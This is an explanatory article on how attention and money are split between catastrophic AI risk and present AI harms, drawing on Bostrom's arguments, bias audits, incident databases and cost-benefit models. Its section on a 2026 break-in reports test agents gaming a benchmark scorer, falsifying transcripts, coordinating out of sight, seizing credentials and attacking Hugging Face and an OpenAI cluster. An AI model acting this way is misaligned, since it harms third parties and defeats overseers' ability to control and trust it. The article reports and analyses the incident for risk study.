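# Future catastrophic AI risks and present AI harms: how attention and resources are divided

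## The two sets of concerns and how they came to compete

The debate over present and future risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is about how to divide attention, money and law between catastrophes that AI might cause and harms it already causes. Researchers, company executives, journalists and legislators all take part. Most of the arguments are older than ChatGPT, but they became a public quarrel only in 2023.

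People who are alarmed about AI can have almost entirely different harms in mind. Some fear that developers will build systems more capable than any human and permanently lose control of them, or that such a system will help a small group make a weapon that kills millions. Others fear that a bad face-recognition match will send the police to the wrong door, that a scoring program will keep someone in jail because of patterns in old data, that a teenager will find a fake nude picture of herself circulating at her school, or that a chatbot will worsen a user's mental health crisis.

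*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills or ruins a very large number of people. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *AI safety* researchers work mainly on failures and misuse of increasingly capable systems, including catastrophic ones. *AI ethics* researchers work mainly on injustice, bias and other harms from systems already in use. Many people do some of both, so the labels describe communities more accurately than individuals.

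### Models, chatbots and narrow systems

Nearly every system in the dispute uses a *model*, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input (a question, a photograph, the chemical sequence of a protein) into an output. A program sets the weights during *training* by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights to reduce them. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to get an answer. The amount of calculation that training or inference needs is called *compute*, and specialised chips do the calculation.

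According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an independent team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers pay for that stage once per model, but they pay for inference every time someone asks a question. Hard questions have also become more expensive to answer, because newer "reasoning" systems generate long intermediate steps first.

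A *general-purpose model* has learned from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks. A *chatbot* is a product that lets people talk to such a model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. When something goes wrong, a company can change a filter or the design of the chat window without training a new model.

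A *narrow scientific system* is one that its builders trained for a single scientific task. The usual example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Weather models are another. The boundary is not always clear. Bengio's team classes AlphaFold 3, a later version that also handles other molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other jobs, such as finding where a small molecule will bind to a protein. But AlphaFold 3 can't write a cover letter or comfort someone, and people usually have that difference in mind when they contrast it with chatbots.

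### Two research communities

People have long worried about machines more intelligent than themselves, but for most of that time the subject stayed at the edge of academic life. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, did much to change that. It starts from a comparison with gorillas, which are stronger than humans but whose fate depends on humans because humans have better brains. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, Bostrom argued, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

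The comparison shows only that such machines would be powerful. To argue that they would also be dangerous, Bostrom needed two further claims, which Brundage sets out in a 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could in principle aim only to count blades of grass. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some sub-goals, such as staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources, are useful whatever the final goal is. Together, they imply that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and to take things that people need. It would also pursue the goal as its designers wrote it, which may differ from what they meant. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave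 the example of a machine instructed to keep humans "safe and happy", which might put everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

Bostrom added an argument about speed. He described the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which a system improves is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard further improvement is. While humans supply the effort, it grows slowly. Past a "crossover point" the system does most of the work on itself, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next, and progress could become explosive unless the difficulty rises as fast. A single project might then get far ahead of all the others before anyone could react.

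Critics focused on this last step. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence is only a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more effort on a technology, measured by funding, reliably speeds it up. Bengio suggested that growing complexity might one day stall AI research, and that human brains may face the same limit. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that an intelligence explosion is a possibility worth studying now, which is a weaker claim than that it will happen. He added that AI already affected billions of people every day, and that governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence ever came.

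AI ethics took shape around that kind of concern, and it began with measurements. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score how likely a defendant was to commit another crime, and concluded that it was biased against Black people. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that the program wrongly rated white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, disputed the analysis. It declined to share its own calculations, which it called proprietary, but disclosed that the score drew on 137 questions and on factors such as education and employment. Defendants could rarely find out how the program had arrived at their scores.

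Two years later, in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The study showed that companies were selling face-analysis software that failed some groups far more often than others, and that an outsider could prove this with a well-chosen set of photographs. It did not measure the risk of wrongful arrest, because guessing gender is a different task from matching a suspect's face to a database.

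The paper appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, one of two AI ethics conferences that started in 2018. In 2021 the same conference published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Timnit Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and two others. They called language models parrots because they believed the models string likely words together without understanding them. They objected to the energy such models consume, to training data too vast for anyone to check for prejudices, and to how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Gebru had by then lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, though Google said she had resigned.

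By 2021, AI ethics and AI safety researchers were writing about the same technology, but not much to each other. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and its newest work often came out as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes ethics researchers as having long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, and safety researchers as having mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems will do.

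### The quarrel of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months the dispute had a mass audience. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter describing a "profound risk" to humanity and calling for a temporary halt to development. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, then publicly voiced his own fears. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They pointed out that experts had been warning for years about risks that were "real and here now".

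The best-known text of that year, a single sentence, followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives it in full. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. Bengio also signed, eight years after Brundage had quoted him as a sceptic.

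The organisers kept the statement to one sentence because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and they wanted to open up the discussion, according to a preamble reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The press release also called it crucial to address the harms that people across the world were already feeling, but most people read only the statement, which did not mention those harms.

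Objections came within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It pointed to the continuing pandemic, the war in Ukraine, which had made nuclear conflict an imminent threat, and climate change, which the statement left out. It also argued that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres immediately. They did not. Their inaction is consistent with the reply's suggestion that most of them probably did not think the danger was so near, but also with their thinking it was near and expecting competitors to carry on without them.

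In late June the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes its main charges in *Big bang, low bar* and answers them. The editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention from the real issues, and said the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Price thought the editors' position close to reckless. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that the editors had no body of expertise that could justify dismissing the warnings of leading scientists. He also asked why people should not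 care about both kinds of risk.

### What has changed since

Both of the worried people from the beginning now have more evidence for their concerns. OpenAI's products alone reach more than one billion people a week, according to *The Work Now Within Reach*, a statement by the company's finance chief (Friar, 2026). CTV News noted in July that this count covers all of OpenAI's products, although ChatGPT accounts for most of it. With so many users, even a rare fault in a chatbot can hurt many people. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, says it is well documented that people use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images of people who did not consent, though nobody has good figures on how common this is.

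AI capabilities have advanced at least as fast. During 2025, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) progressed from reliably finishing some programming jobs of under ten minutes to some of about half an hour. By September 2026, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been unsolved for roughly 90 years. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio's team judged at the time that AI systems could not yet escape human control but were improving at the relevant skills.

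The split also appears in official scientific assessments. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these topics to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, and referred readers with broader concerns to other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel. By contrast, the panel's preliminary report, which the UN (2026) released in July, covers security, human rights and child safety in one assessment. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel.

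### Three questions in one dispute

*Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI's present harms were real. Their argument combined the claim that present harms matter more with the claim that talk of doomsday takes attention or resources away from them, and either could be true without the other. Much of the dispute since then has combined the same two claims, and it has become mixed up with a further disagreement about which AI systems are worth building at all.

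Which problem matters more depends partly on probability and scale, and partly on values, such as how much weight to give to people who are not yet born. Even two people who agree that extinction would be the worse outcome may disagree about where the next million dollars would do the most good.

The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to AI's present harms. It is an empirical claim, and surveys, experiments and budgets can provide evidence for or against it. Price grants that time and money are finite. But some work may address both problems, and the more often it does, the less it matters which problem ranks higher. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a magazine essay of August 2023, that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction threats.

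Which AI systems to build is a separate question. Many people with no settled view on extinction or bias think society should have more systems like AlphaFold and fewer like ChatGPT. Testing that view requires comparing what each kind of system contributes, what resources it uses and whom it harms, which a ranking of risks doesn't show. A protein model doesn't decide who gets a loan, but it may have *dual use*, meaning that it can help people design both drugs and poisons. Someone could consistently believe that extinction is the more serious problem, that talking about it takes nothing from the victims of deepfakes, and that companies should build fewer chatbots.

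## When a risk counts as speculative and a harm as documented

When Mittelstadt and Wachter contrasted "sci-fi" with risks that were "real and here now", they drew two distinctions, one about evidence ("real") and one about time ("here now"). A *speculative risk* is a possible harm whose probability nobody can estimate from past cases of the same kind. A *documented harm* has already happened, has an AI system as a probable cause, and has left evidence that others can check. Many future harms are speculative, but some are of a kind that has happened many times before. And some people are suffering now from harms that AI may or may not have caused.

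| | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Fake pornography of real people: New York authorities shut down 12 websites with about 1,200 victims | Weaker critical thinking among pupils who use AI at school: parents allege it in a lawsuit |
| Future | Next year's AI-assisted cyberattacks: a public list already has 177 for 2026 | A collapse in the value of the world's assets, by up to $500 trillion, because of superintelligence |

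Three of these examples come from the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically collects news of AI harms and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The parents, from eight American states, are suing Google over its Gemini tools in school software. Even if their children's thinking has suffered, phones or changes in teaching might be the cause. The $500 trillion figure comes from a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The cyberattack figures come from *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks published reports of attackers using AI. It lists 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Predicting that there will be some attacks in 2027 doesn't require a theory of superintelligence, though nobody can say how many there will be.

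When a present harm is beyond doubt, it is easy to overlook weak evidence for AI's role in it. In February 2026 an American strike on a primary school in Iran killed people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a list of new entries in the AI Incident Database, includes the strike but describes the targeting system only as "purportedly" AI-enabled, so the part AI played in the deaths is unclear.

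The timing of a harm and the strength of the evidence for it are separate reasons to prioritize it. Someone might put the victims of fake pornography ahead of extinction because those victims exist today, and that reason would stand even if the evidence for extinction risk were excellent. But if they do so because the evidence is better, they must be ready to change their mind when the evidence changes.

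### Grades of evidence

Evidence also comes in degrees. Pure conjecture describes a possible harm without explaining how it would happen. A *theoretical argument* explains how. Bostrom, for example, argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid correction. Critics can dispute the premises of such an argument, but they still have no cases to count.

In a *laboratory demonstration*, a system carries out all or part of a harmful act under conditions researchers arranged. The OECD monitor includes an example from December 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network in Britain without human help, in a test with safeguards disabled. The test showed that the models could break in, but gave little evidence of how often they would succeed against a defended network.

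A *precursor incident* is an unplanned event outside the laboratory that has some features of a feared catastrophe on a smaller scale. In an *isolated case*, the feared harm itself has occurred at least once. Police in Florida reportedly arrested a commercial crabber in 2024 after a false face-recognition match, and Atherton lists a similar arrest in Maryland in 2021. These two arrests prove that the harm can happen, but estimating how often it happens would require knowing how many searches the police ran.

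A *measured rate* shows how often something happens, which isolated cases cannot. Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates are an example, but they cover only wrong guesses about gender. Face recognition therefore has a measured rate for one claim and isolated cases for another, and calling the whole subject "documented" hides the difference. The grade of evidence also doesn't show how bad a harm would be, since even a trivial harm can have a precisely measured rate.

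The investor Marc Andreessen denies that the case for extinction deserves even the lower grades. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI down into premises, identifies two main charges in his argument. The first is that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science. The second is that the story contradicts itself, because it needs an AI system capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. The first charge is fair against conjecture, but Bostrom's argument implies that agents with ordinary goals should start collecting access and resources that nobody told them to collect. People can check this prediction on much weaker systems, and some agents did behave this way in July 2026.

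### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They took no payment, though OpenAI could redact their report. The report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the fullest outside account.

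OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software, and meant each agent to work alone. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

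The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they had concluded from a published paper about the benchmark that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. So they went looking for information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and received full marks.

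OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Early on 12 July, most of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process killed them, probably one not aimed at the attack. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July, the same day an alert set off an investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company did not know about the attack as it happened. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what that meant.

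This was a documented harm to Hugging Face and a strong precursor of the wider loss of human control over AI that people fear. It shows that present-day agents can drop the limits of a task, organise themselves by the hundred and attack a third party for days without human direction. It also supports part of Bostrom's argument with evidence rather than theory alone, since 66 of the 100 agents showed an interest in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials because these are generally useful. Andreessen's contradiction looks weaker too. The agents found previously unknown security flaws because they had misunderstood how a test was marked.

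The incident is much weaker evidence that a loss of control would be permanent. Ordinary measures ended the incident, and some of the agents that lost access just waited for it to return. Several agents ended their runs early so that others could learn from the result, although Bostrom's theory predicts that agents will protect their own existence. Agents falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, and in the cases the investigators saw, they did so to fool the scorer rather than people. A few agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

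The test conditions also matter. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks without applying the safeguards used in its public products. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same benchmark. This is reassuring about ChatGPT but less so about AI companies, because OpenAI had the safeguards and did not use them in the test.

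Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Their task also did not include asking whether the incident was part of a pattern. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A month later, the AI critic Gary Marcus passed on an Axios report that there had been tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, at more than one company, and that most had caused no known harm in the real world. If the report is right, so is Marcus's claim in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated. But the figure comes without a total to compare it with, and it presumably includes both serious break-ins and trivial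 ones.

### What incident databases count

Most data on present harms are also counts without denominators. The two best-known collections both start from news reports. Members of the public and specialists submit media reports to the AI Incident Database, whose editors give each event a number. The numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index, says the database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

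According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models, rather than editors, then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items. An incident has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to one of these. The monitor held about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 at the start of December, an increase of roughly 24 a day.

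That is more than eleven times the AI Incident Database's highest number, and much of the gap comes from the rules about what to count. The OECD's total includes hazards, such as Aschenbrenner's forecast, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. In September it also included several warnings from the heads of AI companies. A critic of catastrophic-risk warnings who cites the total as a count of present harms is therefore including some of those warnings. Automated sorting also mixes tests with actual harms. For instance, the simulated break-in in Britain is classed as an incident, in the same entry as real attacks on the Canadian government.

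A single entry can represent almost any amount of harm. Atherton lists one incident in which Discord's automatic moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 people by mistake, and another in which scammers used a fake picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to try to get a vet's fee from them.

Which harms get documented depends just as much on what people choose to look for. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backwards through the local press, so Kosovo's share of the incidents, about a tenth, overstates its share of the world's AI harm. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as frequencies. An equally patient search might turn up many more cases elsewhere. *From Incidents to Insights*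 (2025) notes that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, and that almost all of those reports are in English.

Most harms never reach a newspaper. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that somebody must first recognise a harm as a failure of AI, and the record must then reach somebody who reports it. The biases at each stage multiply. If two kinds of harm are equally common but one is twice as likely to pass each of four stages, it will appear 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times as often. Sudden and dramatic harms to articulate English speakers are more likely to be reported. The paper's example of a harm that goes unreported is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the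 lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has named the pattern.

Slow harms are also harder to document because of how incidents are defined. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection both define an incident as a single event, so a harm that builds up over years has no single event to record. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which grades the severity of the database's cases, accordingly warns that it doesn't capture worker displacement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same problem in 1,331 incidents involving children, since growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event to report. None of those incidents included a child's own account.

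Trends are also hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI increases the number of reports in the AI Incident Database, while familiarity reduces it by making each failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, shows that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI news was stable. The rise could therefore reflect more harm, more news about AI, or both.

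Databases of this kind can prove that a type of harm occurs, but they don't reliably show how much of it there is, and a missing entry is only weak evidence that no harm occurred. People who think present harms are larger than the record suggests can point to these limits, but they can't use the databases to say how much larger. The omissions also matter for catastrophic risk because, on one account, the slow and scattered harms that the databases miss are the ones that could add up to a disaster.

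### Decisive and accumulative risk

That account comes from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The usual picture of an AI catastrophe is a single blow. Toby Ord, another philosopher, even builds this into the definition and says that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and finds three assumptions in it:

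1. One superintelligent system with the wrong goal is the source of the trouble.
2. Finance, power, factories and communications are so closely connected that the system can quickly reach everything that matters.
3. Nothing pushes back. Each resource it gains makes it more capable, which makes it harder to stop and helps it to gain more.

The July incident bears on the last two. Agents moved from one company's systems into another's, and greater access helped them gain more, but they met resistance within days.

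Under the accumulative hypothesis no single system has to be very powerful. Kasirzadeh defines *accumulative risk* as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This argument has more steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. Many different AI systems each do limited damage. This is a matter of record.
2. The damage spreads through connected parts of society. There are good examples from outside AI, such as one failed power station bringing down others on the same grid.
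3. Damage from different systems interacts, so that the whole is worse than the sum. Faked videos might make people distrust the officials who have to manage a cyberattack. This is plausible, but Kasirzadeh argues for it from theory and from work on other complex systems.
4. Each round leaves society less able to correct itself. The evidence is of the same kind.
5. A shock that a healthy society would have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. Nobody has observed anything like this in a global society.

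Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040 to show how the steps might fit together. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and lost rights have weakened societies, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people can't cooperate because they no longer believe anything they see, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

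An obvious objection is that the story describes a terrible decade but doesn't explain why humanity could not recover from it, as people did after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it did not cause a permanent collapse. The final trigger in the story, an attack that blacks out three continents, would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier accumulated harms contribute to the collapse.

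Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that the model is too complex to predict anything, arguing that its complexity makes it realistic and gives people warning signs to monitor. This isn't yet a strong reply, because nobody knows which signs to look for. The paper leaves the critical thresholds to other work and lists models of the feedback between harms among the next steps. Until somebody builds and tests such models, supporters of the hypothesis can count social decline as evidence for it and dismiss any recovery as temporary.

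The objection therefore succeeds against the last step. The claim that accumulating harms could lead to extinction or permanent ruin is still theoretical, and roughly the same is true of the final step in the decisive hypothesis. The objection is weaker against a milder version that Kasirzadeh mentions, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that could kill millions but people eventually recover, because that version requires no irreversible collapse. Permanent loss might not require a collapse either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which studies existential risk from incremental AI development, traces this idea to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom described a "whimper", a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values. Bostrom is the writer critics most associate with sudden takeover, but he had allowed for a slow route twelve years before *Superintelligence*.

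If any of these slow routes is real, present harms and catastrophic risks overlap, because some events belong to both. But evidence that a harm occurred doesn't show that it contributes to a catastrophe. For example, a scam that used a faked celebrity video and cost a woman in Ontario $14,000 is a documented harm, but the claim that such scams are helping to weaken a society's ability to survive a crisis is speculative, however many of them a database holds.

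*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a bolder argument from the overlap. It holds that AI can endanger humanity only through human frailty, that there are independent reasons to reduce the relevant frailties, and that work on AI takeover therefore needs few resources of its own. The July incident gives the first premise some support, since people at OpenAI left safeguards off and missed an early warning. But the conclusion does not follow even if the premises about frailty are true. Somebody had to study the agents to learn that isolated ones would find one another and form a swarm, because knowing that people make mistakes was not enough for OpenAI to predict it.

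## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against a known harm

A foundation might be certain that fake pornography ruins lives and unsure whether AI will ever threaten humanity, but evidence about these harms isn't enough to decide how much to spend on each problem. People who put catastrophic risk first usually rely on *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. For example, a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5.

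### The argument in numbers

The case for putting an AI catastrophe ahead of known harms has four premises:

1. There is a real chance that advanced AI will kill everyone, or nearly everyone.
2. Work that people could pay for now would lower that chance.
3. When outcomes are uncertain, people should choose the option that saves the most lives in expectation.
4. The same money would save fewer lives if people spent it on a known harm.

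Suppose a programme lowers the chance that all eight billion people die by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.99%. The number of lives it saves in expectation is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

A programme against a known harm would have to save more than 800,000 people for the same money to do better. But if the work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a thousand times less, 0.00001 percentage points, the expected saving falls to 800 lives, and a programme that reliably saves 1,000 people is the better choice. The catastrophe is equally bad and almost equally likely in both cases, so the different result comes from how much the work reduces the risk.

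The value of work on a catastrophic risk depends on how much it reduces the risk. Public debate is nearly always about the total risk, which only limits how large that reduction can be. If nobody knows how to lower a 10% risk, the only work worth funding is research into how to lower it. A cheap fix that halved a 0.1% risk of human extinction would save four million lives in expectation.

Counting lives also leaves out most of the harm AI is known to cause now. A wrongful arrest or a fake nude picture rarely kills anyone. Economists can convert these harms into a common unit, such as money or years of healthy life, but somebody has to decide how many cases of a teenager being humiliated are as bad as one death, and reasonable people will disagree.

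### Counting only people alive today

The calculation above gives no weight to people who are not yet born. Some of the best-known defenders of work on existential risk give them a great deal of weight. Many *longtermists*, people particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good future lives. Critics who reject this argument sometimes think they have also rejected the case for preventing catastrophes.

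Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't need the longtermist argument. They also think a democratic government couldn't use that argument, because it treats extinction as such an overwhelming loss that almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be worth a minuscule reduction in its probability, and voters would not accept that. So they apply the same cost-benefit method that American agencies use for road safety.

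They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. From estimates by Toby Ord (10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they get a combined risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They then work out what a package of preventive measures would be worth to the United States:

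1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion.
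5. The benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The $7 million is the Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the *value of a statistical life*. Agencies estimate it from what people pay to avoid small risks, or from the extra wages they want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

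On these figures the package is worth its cost, and about 80% of the benefit, $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Most of the calculation is arithmetic or standard government practice, but the 0.1-point reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds like this one and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They consider this estimate cautious and think 0.5 points more likely. But the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, and at 0.01 points it would cost six times what it is worth.

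Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that the chapter lists for the package, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for defences against pandemics. The chapter is therefore better support for spending on catastrophic risks in general than for spending on AI. By the same standards, though, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000.

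In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from a rough calculation. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than the country's annual economic output per person, which is about $85,000. If people spread the cost over 20 years, they should be willing to pay about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, provided that the spending eliminates the risk.

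His model adds that proviso. A typical person divides income between ordinary consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which either strikes or doesn't at the end of ten years. If the person spends *x* on safety, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α is how quickly money removes that share. The person should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth only as much as the consumption it replaces. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP on the problem would eliminate half of the removable risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case. Counting one future generation as large as today's population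 raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero. The best choice is to spend nothing when

(share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate) × (number of years) × (value of removing that risk, in years of GDP)

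is less than 1. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3, and the right amount to spend drops from almost a sixth of the economy to nothing.

The result changes a great deal with a number that nobody can measure. Jones drew the initial risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, and the effectiveness of spending evenly from almost the whole possible range, because there was no data to narrow either. The 8.1% average is not quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one level of spending without knowing which of the simulations resembles its own world. The model does show that a selfish person who cares nothing for future generations could rationally pay a lot for AI safety, if the risk is around 1% and money can reduce it.

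Jones weighs safety against consumption in general, and Shulman and Thornley ask only whether their package is worth its cost. Neither analysis compares spending to prevent AI catastrophes with spending to reduce AI's present harms. One percent of GDP is about $850 per American per year, and that money could come from spending on cars and holidays rather than from audits of hiring software.

### Why the larger stake does not take the whole budget

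Even when the two causes compete for one budget, the more important one should not necessarily get all of it. The next dollar should go where it does the most good, and its *marginal value*, the good it does on top of earlier spending, usually falls as a programme grows. The first researchers in a field pick the easiest useful problems, which leaves harder or less useful ones for those who join later.

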